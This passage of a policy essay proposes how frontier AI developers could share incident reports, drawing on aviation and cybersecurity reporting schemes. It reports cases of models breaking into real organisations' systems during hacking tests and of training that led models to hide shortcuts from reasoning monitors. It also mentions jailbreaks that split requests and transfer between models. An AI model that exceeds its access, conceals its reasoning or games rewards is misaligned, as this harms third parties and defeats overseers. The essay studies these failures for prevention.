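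The two reasons lead to the same decision, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each mattered. In the economic models, shared information makes a rival safer, so society always gains when a firm shares more, provided that sharing doesn't put customers off. These models leave out the safety reason, which is that information about AI research can also make a rival faster. If McCandlish is right about that, withholding the information could be good for the public as well as for Anthropic.

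This argument does not apply to most incidents. METR was studying the speed of research, where the evidence of risk is nearly the same information as how to make progress. In July, Anthropic published how many test runs it had searched and what its models had done in them without explaining how it trains those models. The argument is stronger for a failure in training, whose cause may itself be a trade secret.

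METR's agreement with Anthropic also offers a partial solution. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. Competitors who received an incident report on those terms would at least know that something was missing.

### How investors and customers reacted in 2026

If disclosure is as harmful as companies fear, the 2026 disclosures should have done some visible damage, but share prices are little help in detecting it. Anthropic, which disclosed the most incidents, was not yet listed in July. As of 5 November it was still preparing to sell shares to the public, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Meta was listed, but it earns most of its money from advertising, so one incident in a test would be hard to detect in its share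 price.

Anthropic's plans for that sale are a little more informative. More than three months after the company disclosed the July incidents, NDTV reported that the sale could be the biggest initial public offering ever. The disclosures had evidently not made the company give up on a very large sale. But the report was a forecast, not a price investors had paid, and the forecast might have been higher without the incidents.

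Older research is less reassuring. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Campbell and others, which found that some publicly announced security breaches significantly reduced the companies' market value. But such studies measure the combined effect of the breach and its announcement, while a company deciding whether to disclose needs to know only how much the announcement adds.

There is less evidence of how customers react. The clearest reaction came from Meta, which suspended its work with Mercor after Mercor's breach in the spring. But that breach put Meta's own training secrets at risk, and a customer whose data is safe has less reason to leave.

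The companies that disclosed incidents in 2026 were not equally free to stay silent. Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI probably could not have kept its role secret for long. Meta was confirming a press report. Anthropic is the better test of why a developer discloses, because the victims it had reached had noticed nothing. It may have expected the story to come out through Irregular or Irregular's other customers. It may also have found it easier to disclose second. Gal-Or and Ghose found that when one firm commits first, it shares more than it otherwise would, because it expects its rival to follow. A simpler explanation for Anthropic's timing is that it started looking for incidents only after OpenAI's post.

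This evidence is thin, but it suggests that disclosure may damage a company's reputation less than companies fear, at least when nobody has suffered serious harm. In the worked example, if open disclosure cost A less than $6 million, A would disclose without any further incentive. A private warning to competitors should cost even less.

### Whether rivalry or law is the bigger obstacle

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes two obstacles to cooperation between developers. Competition gives developers a reason to put safety second and to keep what they know to themselves. They also worry about antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree on or tell each other. Felstead argues that even a legally unfounded worry can deter cooperation, and notes that Anthropic has asked US regulators to clarify which kinds of safety cooperation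 the law allows.

Rivalry probably matters more than legal risk. Anthropic mentioned competitors, not lawsuits, when it explained its redactions. In Gordon and colleagues' model, sharing collapses even without legal risk. The Frontier Model Forum's members have had an agreement to share safety information since March 2025, so their lawyers have presumably accepted that some sharing is legal. Even so, OpenAI apparently did not warn other developers before the Hugging Face breach, although its staff may not have realised that there was anything to warn about.

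A legal worry can stop a warning before anyone weighs its benefits. An engineer may want to call a counterpart at another company immediately, but a lawyer who is unsure of the rules will tell the engineer to wait. Legal obstacles are also easier to remove than competitive pressure, because a government can publish guidance on what developers may tell each other but can't easily stop them from competing.

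In the worked example, removing the legal risks would be enough on its own to persuade A to share only if those risks made up at least $14 million of the $20 million cost. If they made up $10 million, A would still face a cost of $10 million for a gain of $6 million, and would stay silent. But other incentives would then need to add only $4 million instead of $14 million, so legal reform would make them more effective.

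Nobody has published a proper breakdown of how much each reason for keeping an incident quiet matters, and the balance probably differs between incidents. Competition is likely to be the main reason when a report would reveal how a developer trains its models. Competitors would gain almost nothing from learning about a wrong setting in a contractor's test network, so if a developer keeps that quiet, fear of lawsuits and bad publicity is a better explanation.

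## Deciding what to share and writing the report

A developer that decides to warn its competitors still has to choose which events deserve a warning, how soon to send it and how much detail to include.

### Which events to share

The simplest rule is to share only events that hurt somebody outside the company. Recipients then get few reports and can take each one seriously. But under this rule OpenAI would have had nothing to share in late May 2026, when its staff saw models reaching the internet without permission, because no outsider had been hurt.

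The rule would also exclude several failures that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations with its models between May 2025 and April 2026. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) attributes this to a label marking the conversations as internal use. Other developers may exempt internal traffic too, so they would want to know about this even if none of the roughly 50,000 people involved asked anything dangerous. In another case, a bug taught an early version of a model to carry out bad behaviour that it was only supposed to admit. Anthropic noticed and restarted the training from an earlier point, so this was a near miss.

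A broad trigger would catch all these events, but also so many unimportant ones that they would be hard to find. One such trigger would be any sign of internet access during a test. Anthropic's August search alone found 9.2 million records with such signs, but no new case as serious as the four it already knew about. Even a much stricter rule could create a lot of reading. If each of the Frontier Model Forum's six members sent the others ten reports a week, each would receive 50, which would take 25 hours a week to read at half an hour per report.

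The Frontier Model Forum warns that vague triggers cause a different problem, because each company interprets them differently. The Forum's sharing agreement covers three categories: flaws in frontier models, threats such as attempts to access them without authorisation, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A jailbreak fits easily, but a wrong setting in a contractor's test network fits less well because the flaw is in the network rather than in a model. That kind of fault affected at least three developers in 2026.

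A reasonable compromise is a short list of events that always lead to a notice, with everything else left to judgement. Based on the incidents of 2026, the list could be:

- A model entered a system or network that it had no permission to use.
- A safeguard stopped working on real traffic.
- An error in training or testing made a safety measurement unreliable.
- A supplier, tool or benchmark that other developers use had a dangerous fault.

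For anything else, an engineer can ask whether another developer would check something after learning about it. This test includes most useful near misses and excludes one-off oddities.

A voluntary scheme can set such low thresholds because nobody gets fined for sending a report. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined nine safety-critical US industries and found that reporting systems rarely both produce lessons and hold companies to account, since the two goals tend to require opposite designs.

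Wei and Heim also favour taking reports from several kinds of people. The longer version of their paper cites a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife, in which air traffic staff sent 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that others had sent. For AI, this is a reason to accept reports from vendors and victims as well as developers. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face and Irregular each knew things that OpenAI did not.

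### Grading by what the recipient should do

People usually grade an incident by how much harm it did or could have done. Wei and Heim, for example, distinguish a hazard, a situation where the hazard is exposed to the outside world, a near miss and an event that causes harm. Anthropic judged its own intrusions partly by the model's behaviour, noting that Claude had acted badly but had kept trying to solve the exercise it was set throughout.

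These grades matter to victims and regulators, but they don't tell a competitor how quickly to react. An open route that no model has found yet is only a hazard, and it may still be a good reason to stop another company's tests today. For sharing between developers, it makes more sense to grade a report by what the recipient should do next. Three grades would probably be enough:

| Grade | What the recipient should do | When to send the first notice | Example |
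|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Suspend the activity and check it now | Within a day | A contractor's "sealed" test network is open to the internet |
| Search | Look through old records within two weeks | Within a week | A scoring system can read a model's reasoning |
| Note | Consider it at the next review of procedures | In a monthly summary | An employee's unmonitored AI agent deletes other people's computing jobs |

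The sender has a reason to choose a low grade because it makes the failure look less embarrassing, so recipients should be able to raise the grade.

### The first notice and the full analysis

The first notice should contain only what the developer knows before finding the cause: what happened, which activity it affects and what to check. For instance, Anthropic's first notice in July 2026 could have been just two sentences: "Claude models, including Mythos 5, entered real organisations' systems during hacking tests built by Irregular. Anyone running similar tests should suspend them."

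The cause, the exact number of cases and any explanation of the model's motives can come after the first notice. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines which assume a finished analysis lead to premature reports or place unrealistic burdens on the sender. The Forum's members would benefit from looser legal deadlines, but Anthropic's hasty diagnosis in July supports the warning. A developer can avoid this problem by labelling the first notice as provisional, numbering each version and sending corrections to everyone who received the earlier one.

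### A report form, filled in

The OECD's common reporting framework has 29 criteria and is meant mainly to help policymakers understand incidents across countries and sectors. Engineers at another developer need fewer but more technical fields.

Google provided a good case for trying out such a form in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explained that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during a training run. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the main figures. In the form below, the grade and the confidence levels are judgements based on those figures, and the test comes from Redwood Research.

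| Field | What the sender writes | Google's training run |
|---|---|---|
| Grade and version | Stop, search or note; provisional or final | Search; final |
| Model and stage | The kind of model, and whether the event happened in training, testing or use | A small training run, not part of any production model |
| What was expected | What the developer thought the system would do | The penalty would make the model take fewer shortcuts |
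| What happened | Observations, with the measure behind each number | Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |
| How it was found | The alert, search or accident that revealed it | Google analysed an existing run to estimate the effect of training on reasoning |
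| Suspected cause | The best current explanation | The penalty depended partly on the reasoning, so the model could avoid it by keeping quiet |
| A test for others | A check that recipients can run on their own records | Change only the reasoning in recorded attempts and see whether the score changes |
| Fixes tried | What the developer changed and whether it worked | Google hid the reasoning in a comparable run, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant |
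| Confidence | How sure the sender is of each main claim | Fairly high for the cause, because of the comparison run. Low for the size of the effect in a larger model |
| Handling limits | Who may see the report and what they may use it for | None, because Google published it |

The "what happened" field needs care because the numbers are easy to misread. The 61% drop is in how often certain words appeared, not in how many shortcuts the model openly discussed. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, matching the 26% rise. Of these, 11 would have gone unmentioned in its reasoning at the start and 46 at the end, so the number mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, or about 10%. A developer that monitors reasoning needs to know both that silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled and that most shortcuts still left some trace in the reasoning.

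The test is probably the most valuable field, because recipients can use it without trusting the sender's diagnosis. Besides the test in the table, Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning) suggests having someone read 100 random samples of exactly what the scoring system receives. The reader is almost certain to see a leak if reasoning has leaked into 8% of all samples, but has only an 18% chance if it has leaked into 0.2%. At that lower rate, the reader would need about 1,500 samples to have a 95% chance.

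Automatically changing the reasoning in many recorded attempts is a better way to find rare leaks. The sender should also describe a normal result, because scores often vary a little at random and a small difference may mean nothing.

### Three developers with the same error

Google was at least the third frontier developer to disclose this error. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that scoring code had access to the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected episodes involved operating computer interfaces, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected two earlier models, and Anthropic did not know how much it had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. Redwood Research pointed out that Anthropic had already reported a separate, much smaller leak in one of those earlier models.

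OpenAI disclosed the error next, in May. It had built a tool to detect this kind of training and used it to check past runs, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (RL is reinforcement learning, training by reward). The tool found that the systems scoring some recent models had been given those models' reasoning.

In August Anthropic lowered its estimate for Mythos Preview to 5.1%, but it also listed leaks in newer models, including in 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It admitted that it had believed almost all the leaks were gone before it found more. These corrections are a good reason to include a field for confidence in the report.

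Developers have more reason to hide training failures than testing failures, so it is encouraging that three of them published this one. But there is no evidence that one company's disclosure led the next to look. Google analysed an existing run, which may have been older than Anthropic's April report. Mowshowitz quotes Google as saying that it avoids training directly against its monitors and encourages the rest of the industry to keep models' reasoning transparent. That is good advice, but a developer can agree with it and still have the bug. A private notice in April with a test attached would have given every developer a reason to check. Redwood Research thought a few hours of one person's time should have been enough to notice the error in Anthropic's earlier models.

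### What to leave out

Some details make a report more useful to recipients but also more dangerous if it leaks. Wei and Heim warn that sharing security vulnerabilities carries risks, though they consider sharing safety hazards critical to learning. A developer reporting a jailbreak can say which safeguard failed and on what kind of request, but leave out the text that bypassed it. Recipients can't then test that text on their own models, and may wrongly conclude that those models are safe. The developer can send the text separately to one named security contact at each company, ideally after fixing its own safeguard.

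Anthropic published the transcript of a Mythos 5 intrusion so that others could build on its analysis. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, the model still attacked. Another developer could run a similar experiment on its own model with the transcript, but not with a summary. Attackers may also learn from a transcript, so the victim should have time to close the entry point before anyone publishes the transcript.

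Developers can often share the lesson of an incident involving biological or chemical weapons without sharing the dangerous knowledge. Another developer can learn from Anthropic's missing filters without seeing the contractors' conversations, as long as it knows that a label on internal traffic switched the filters off. This is harder when a model gives a dangerous answer with its filters running, because other developers need the question to check whether their own filters would stop it. A government testing body could keep the question and try it on each company's model, which would be slower but would avoid passing it around.

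Leaving out training secrets can make it impossible to judge how serious an incident was. OpenAI did not say how much reinforcement learning its affected models had gone through, because that figure is commercially sensitive. Redwood Research called it the most important fact missing from the company's post. The scoring system that could see the reasoning had graded 1.5% of the attempts by one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model lost marks for revealing a goal it shouldn't have had in one in a thousand of those graded attempts, a million attempts in total would have included 15 penalties that taught it to hide the goal, and a billion would have included 15,000.

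OpenAI partly solved this by giving a comparison instead of the number. It had run experiments to see how much of this training it takes to change a model's reasoning, and all but one used more affected samples than the training of any model it had released. Redwood Research found this compelling for the kinds of change OpenAI had tested, but less so for rarer ones, such as a model no longer mentioning hostile goals.

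Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusions but added that the post would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI had picked its evidence to look good. Competitors may well read one another's reports that way, so senders should mark each omission and say whether it affects the conclusions.

### Hiding the sender among six companies

De-identification, which means removing whatever shows who sent a report, does little to hide the sender in a group as small as the Frontier Model Forum. Before reading any details, an outsider who guesses at random will be right one time in six, and another member will be right one time in five because it knows it didn't send the report.

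The details then quickly reduce the number of possible senders. If a report describes an incident in a test built by Irregular, the members known to have had one are Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Meta could rule itself out, leaving Anthropic and OpenAI, and a release date or an unusual model ability would probably show which of them sent the report. The sender could remove those details, but recipients most need the fields that contain them, such as the model, its stage of development and the suspected cause. Even if a report is well disguised, other members can identify the sender if the incident later becomes public and they recognise it.

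One remedy is to delay the report until more companies could plausibly have sent it. This may work for a lesson about training that will still apply in six months, but it is a bad idea for an open test network, where even a day's delay can matter.

Pooling means combining several companies' cases into one report. By October 2026, companies could have used such a report to disclose that three developers had accidentally scored their models' reasoning, and to list the tests that revealed the error, without linking any detail to a company. Pooling spreads the embarrassment, but it doesn't do much to hide which companies were involved. If three of six members had made the error, an outsider who suspected a particular member would have a 50% chance of being right. The first company to find a problem also has no other cases to pool with its own, even though others need its warning soonest.

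The most promising remedy is an intermediary who receives the full report, questions the sender and rewrites it for the other members, much as NASA does for US aviation. Wei and Heim would call such a report confidential rather than anonymous, because the intermediary knows who sent it. The intermediary can remove phrasing that might identify the sender, check a secret figure without passing it on and notice when two companies have the same problem.

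OpenAI's disclosure suggests that an outside reader can also improve a report. Redwood Research read an early draft and struggled to evaluate key claims, and OpenAI then added answers to Redwood's most important questions. But an intermediary needs staff who understand frontier training, and holding every member's secrets would make it a target for spies and hackers. It also can't hide which company a report came from if the technical details fit only one.

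When a fault is in a shared product, the vendor can act as the intermediary. Irregular could have told every customer that its test was open to the internet without saying who discovered the problem or needing details about anyone's model.

Members will often guess correctly who sent a report, so a developer deciding what to include should assume that the other five will recognise it as the sender. Limits on how members may use a report therefore probably protect the sender better than hiding its name. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement allows recipients to use shared information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, tests and incident response plans. A member that recognises a rival's failure can't use the report to win over the rival's customers without breaking the agreement.

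## Protecting those who report: lessons from aviation

For decades, US aviation has relied on keeping names hidden and limiting how incident reports can be used. Its reporting schemes also protect individual employees. This matters for AI because an engineer or tester often learns of a failure before the company's leaders do, and may have caused it.

### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

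On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control as they approached Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, uncovered the near miss only after the crash.

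The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, started a reporting programme in May 1975. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its power to fine pilots and suspend their licences would discourage people from reporting. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run a new programme. This programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), opened in April 1976 with FAA funding.

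NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other witness sends it in, with their name and address on a separate strip at the top.
2. Two analysts screen it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert, without names, to whoever is able to fix the problem.
3. Analysts combine reports about the same event and choose some for closer study. They may telephone the reporter with questions, which they couldn't do if reports were anonymous.
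4. NASA removes all identifying details and returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing.
5. The finished account goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original report.

NASA can't order anyone to fix a reported problem, but it can pass the concern on to those responsible. In 2023, for example, it passed on a concern about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, and the airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that was hard to see in bad weather.

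The system received 106,087 reports in 2023. NASA says it now usually receives more than 10,000 a month, but in February 2026 it received 8,846. It issued 36 alerts that month, about one for every 246 reports. Most of the other lessons reach pilots through the database, research studies and a monthly newsletter.

Reporters get two kinds of legal protection. The FAA may not use the report itself to take action against them, except where it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the reporter meets four conditions:

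- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a sign that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip provides that proof, so NASA doesn't need to keep anyone's name. The waiver is most valuable to a pilot who suspects that the FAA will find out anyway. But it covers only the FAA's penalties, so an airline could still discipline the pilot.

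### Airline programmes and pooled data

The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which began in 1997, addresses the threat of discipline by the employer. Airline staff report safety problems, and the response is correction instead of punishment, according to the FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs*. A committee with members from the airline's management, the union and the FAA decides whether to accept each report. Nobody can use an accepted report as a basis for discipline, and federal rules protect it from public disclosure.

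Wei and Heim note that the FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of employees. One covers air traffic controllers, and another arrangement matches their reports with pilots' reports of the same event.

These protections work only while staff trust them. American and Delta once withdrew from ASAP over concerns that pilots would be punished for what they disclosed, according to AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*. Government inspectors cited by AVweb also found the opposite problem, since some employees thought the programme was an amnesty for everything.

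Airlines also pool their data through Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which started in October 2007 with four airlines. MITRE, the non-profit research organisation that analyses the data, says 46 airlines take part, covering over 99% of US airline operations. The pool combines staff reports with aircraft recordings and radar data, so analysts can check what staff remember against what the aircraft did.

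Each airline signs an agreement with MITRE and in return can compare itself with the rest of the industry, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. A similar exchange could help persuade reluctant AI developers to share incidents. It also helps that MITRE isn't an airline, so no airline has to give its records to a competitor.

ASIAS's *About* attributes the trust among members to a guarantee that sensitive data would be used only to advance safety. CANSO, an international association of air traffic control providers, spells out what such a guarantee excludes in *Safety Data Governance* (2024), which bars members from using one another's data for oversight or regulatory compliance, or to support commercial, competitive, punitive or litigation activities. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement lists permitted uses instead. A list of forbidden uses would give an engineer at another developer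 a clearer idea of what might happen to a report.

Limits like these can also hinder investigators. The NTSB may ask ASIAS only for information related to specific US airline accidents. It needs approval from a board that includes industry representatives, and it can't publish the information without that board's review and consent.

### Where just culture draws the line

These programmes follow a principle called just culture, which protects people from punishment for honest mistakes they report but does not excuse recklessness or deliberate wrongdoing. ASAP, for example, protects a pilot who reports misreading a clearance, but it excludes cases involving gross negligence, apparent criminal activity, drug or alcohol abuse, or intentional falsification.

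At an AI developer, the rule would protect an engineer who left a test network open to the internet by mistake, but not one who knew it was open and ran the test anyway to meet a deadline, or one who deleted the logs afterwards.

Routine shortcuts are harder to judge. An engineer may skip a check because the whole team skips it and the manager approves. Skipping it is deliberate, so a rule that excludes deliberate violations from protection would leave the engineer unprotected, and the company would be less likely to hear about a habit that affects every test. A review committee can treat such a case as a problem with the team's procedures, which is one reason to have one that includes someone who knows how the work is done in practice.

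The ASRS does not fully follow the principle, because its waiver excludes accidents. If two pilots make the same honest mistake and one crashes, only the other can use the waiver. This is a reasonable compromise, since accidents get an official investigation anyway, and the public would probably not accept automatic leniency after a fatal crash. But an AI scheme with the same exclusion would need to define "accident" carefully. If the term covered every intrusion into an outside company's systems, staff would lose protection in the cases that other developers most need to hear about.

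### Whether voluntary reporting prevents accidents

It is hard to show that these schemes reduce accidents. NASA calls the number of accidents prevented by ASRS "unknowable", though it credits ASRS reports with contributing to several safety rules, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which limits distractions for pilots during critical parts of a flight.

One statistical study, by Gao and others (2021), examined how voluntary reports and accidents in US commercial aviation changed together over time. According to *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), they found that accidents "Granger-cause" voluntary reporting. This means that past accidents help to predict the number of reports, even after one takes past reports into account. In its simplest form, the test fits an equation like this:

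reports this month = *a* + *b* × reports last month + *c* × accidents last month + error

If *c* is reliably different from zero, accidents Granger-cause reports, which means that past accidents help predict later reports. They may not cause them, because something else, such as a change in air traffic, could affect both. The finding fits the idea that a crash makes people more willing to report hazards. More importantly, it is not evidence that their reports prevent later crashes.

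The number of reports doesn't show whether reporting has made flying safer either. It can rise because flying has become more dangerous, because more people are flying or because staff trust the system more. ASRS reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, mainly because the pandemic grounded so many flights. ASIAS now covers nearly all US airline flights, so there is no good comparison group. Accidents are also rare, and aircraft, training and air traffic control have all changed since 1976.

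There is better evidence that protection affects what organisations learn. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examined 2,208 voluntary reports from European airline pilots and found that confidential reporting improved learning from incidents. How often pilots reported depended on the kind of error they had made, and the lessons were weakest for incidents caused by poor decisions. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites interviews with pilots working in Greece, who said that fear of blame, stigma and career damage discourages reporting.

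Voluntary reporting gets particular hazards fixed, as at Los Angeles airport. Those fixes have probably prevented some accidents, but any figure would be a guess.

### The warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. Several reporting systems already held records of close calls between helicopters and airliners there. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) gives these counts:

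| Source | Period | Close calls near the airport | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar, within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 | 390 |
| Radar, within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 | 2.2 |
| Pilots' ASAP reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 | 1.5 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 | 0.7 |
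| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 | 0.2 |
| ASRS reports | 1988 to 2024 | 33 | Under 0.1 |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 | 0 |

The number 85 appears twice by coincidence. The final report shows that the larger figure, 15,214, came from radar. In March 2025, according to FlightGlobal, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy had said that the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time". The figure includes many encounters in which the pilots may have seen each other and kept a legal distance, so it isn't a count of near-collisions.

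Still, the reports contained clear warnings. In April 2024 an airline pilot told the ASRS about passing over a helicopter roughly 300 feet below, without any warning from controllers, and asked for better separation between airplanes and helicopters. After a near miss in 2013, controllers at the airport had formed a working group that proposed moving or removing the helicopter route involved. The FAA did not adopt the proposal. It also refused to mark the danger spots on pilots' charts, saying that "hotspots" was a term for ground hazards.

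The reports of close calls were easy to miss because they made up only about one in 190 of the pilots' ASAP reports about the airport and one in 1,900 of the controllers' mandatory reports. An automated FAA system flagged 874 risky encounters in the area over three years, but the staff who reviewed them focused on whether anyone had broken a rule and classified none as a near midair collision.

The information was also scattered. The airline, PSA, took part in ASIAS but couldn't see the radar measurements, and PSA's own data took three to six months to appear in ASIAS. The Army did not take part. Many helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft were setting off collision alarms in airliners, and one operator changed its procedures when it found out.

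Fear of retaliation explains only part of the failure. Some FAA staff told investigators they feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one specialist would speak only after she had retired. But the airport's controllers said they were comfortable filing reports, and the FAA still didn't act on what they had reported. Army pilots also described a generally non-punitive atmosphere, yet they had filed no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the crash.

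Government inspectors had already found in 2012 that the controllers' programme was collecting data without using it effectively, according to Claims Journal's *Federal Air Safety Program Falling Short* (2012). The NTSB named the FAA's failures to review available data and to act on recommendations among the causes of the collision, and the FAA has since admitted that it did not act on warnings, as Insurance Journal's *FAA Admits Faulure to Act on Warnings Before Jet-Copter Collision* (2026) reported.

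### What pilots could not report about the 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software that relied on a single faulty sensor reading repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals.

The day before the first crash, another Lion Air crew had the same problem on the same aircraft and landed safely. Indonesia's investigators found that the captain's written report mentioned some of the faults, but not the stall warning that continued throughout the flight or the switches the crew used to stop the nose-down movements. The mechanics and the next crew therefore didn't know how serious the problem was.

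The near miss before TWA 514 was understood but not passed on to other airlines. The Lion Air crew did write a report, but they couldn't have explained the cause because nobody had told them about the software, which people at Boeing understood. Boeing's engineers had also discovered in 2017 that a warning meant to show when two of these sensors disagreed did not work on many of the aircraft, but the company told the FAA only after the first crash. Collecting reports from users is therefore a poor way to find out what the manufacturer already knows.

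An AI developer's customers are in a similar position to those pilots. Customers can report that a model behaved strangely, but only the developer's own staff can report problems in its training, such as accidentally penalising the model for explaining its reasoning.

### What would and would not transfer to AI

The ASRS works partly because thousands of crews fly similar aircraft into the same airports. One report about a confusing sign may mean little, but ten from different airlines show that the sign is the problem. A reporting system for AI incidents could not wait for such patterns, because the Frontier Model Forum has only six members and perhaps a handful of people know about any particular training error. Analysts would have to investigate single reports in depth.

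Removing names would also protect an AI engineer less than it protects a pilot, because a manager who recognises the error will probably know which few people could have reported it. Engineers therefore need protection that still applies if their employer works out who made the report.

AI developers also need reports sooner than airlines do. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a lesson that takes six months to arrive is still useful, but an AI developer may have replaced the model by then. Even the five working days that the ASRS allows for screening would have been too slow in July 2026, when Anthropic had about a day to warn the UK institute before its test began.

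Pooling machine data may transfer from aviation to AI better than collecting personal reports. There are few frontier developers, but they hold enormous numbers of records, and logs capture events that nobody noticed or wanted to report. An intermediary like MITRE could, for instance, collect each developer's rate of unexpected outside connections per million test runs and tell each one how it compares with the others.

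To do this, developers would first have to agree on what to count. The NTSB found that the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter between aircraft, which made it hard to compare airports or follow trends. AI incidents have no standard definition either, and the UK institute and Anthropic used different ones when they counted their 2026 incidents.

### Protecting a developer's own staff

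Copying the ASRS's immunity would do little for AI engineers. The immunity is valuable to pilots because the FAA can take away their licences, but engineers don't need a licence to train a model. They are more likely to worry about losing their job, a promotion or their shares in the company. ASAP is the better precedent because it restrains the employer as well as the regulator.

A developer could promise in writing not to punish staff for honest mistakes that they report promptly. A committee of one manager, one representative chosen by the staff and one independent safety expert could decide which reports qualify. The staff's representative matters because few AI engineers have a union to speak for them.

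Staff would also need somewhere outside the company to report to, in case their managers ignore them. This is harder to arrange in AI than in aviation, because a report about a training failure can reveal trade secrets, while a pilot's report of a near miss rarely does. Developers would have to exempt such reports from their confidentiality agreements, and the recipient would have to keep the secrets safe and be unable to use them commercially.

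Whistleblower laws protect only some of the people who report safety problems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends clear protections for whistleblowers and, separately, a system for reporting harmful events. A whistleblower typically accuses an employer of wrongdoing or of hiding a serious danger, whereas an engineer who reports leaving a network open is mainly admitting their own mistake, and the danger may look too small to qualify for protection. California's 2025 frontier AI law, for example, protects certain employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and most near misses would not meet that standard.

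Finally, staff need to see that reporting achieves something. Pierobon (2026) argues in *Trusting the Process* that voluntary systems depend on people believing that their reports will get a meaningful response. The NTSB suggests making reports easier to file and telling pilots what has changed because of them. In AI, whoever receives a report could acknowledge it within a day, say who is looking into it, and later tell the reporter what the company did.

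The scheme should also invite reports of things that merely seem odd. The OpenAI staff who handled the June 2026 alert saw no need to stop the run, so they probably wouldn't have reported it under a rule that covered only serious incidents. NASA accepts reports of events however insignificant they seemed, and its analysts decide which ones matter.

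## Passing warnings quickly: lessons from cybersecurity

Security teams need warnings much sooner than airlines do, because a criminal who has broken into one bank can try the same method on another that afternoon. Security teams have therefore built faster ways to warn one another, which AI developers could copy or join.

To see how well these would work for AI, suppose a developer finds a new jailbreak that gets its model to help with a cyberattack by splitting the request into innocent-looking steps. The jailbreak also works on three competitors' models. Attacks have transferred between companies' models before. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used open models to construct strings of text that defeated safeguards, and the same strings worked, with varying success, on chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

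### How an ISAC passes on an alert

ISACs go back to Presidential Decision Directive 63, which President Clinton signed in May 1998. Private companies ran most of the power, telephone and banking systems that the US government wanted to protect, so the directive encouraged them to set up a centre for exchanging warnings. It described a single centre, but industries preferred to have their own. The financial industry opened one of the first, FS-ISAC, in 1999.

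Most ISACs are non-profits. Companies join voluntarily, agree to keep what they learn confidential and usually pay an annual fee that rises with their size. The fees pay for analysts and the systems that carry alerts. Some ISACs have also relied on government money. A large ISAC has staff on duty around the clock, while a small one may have only a few analysts.

An alert typically travels like this:

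1. A member notices an attack and sends the ISAC a description, with technical traces such as the attacker's internet addresses. It also says whether the ISAC may name it.
2. Analysts check the report, compare it with what other members have sent and add advice.
3. The ISAC sends the alert to its members by email, through a secure website or as a data feed that their security software can read.
4. Members search their logs for the same traces, block the addresses and tell the ISAC what they found.
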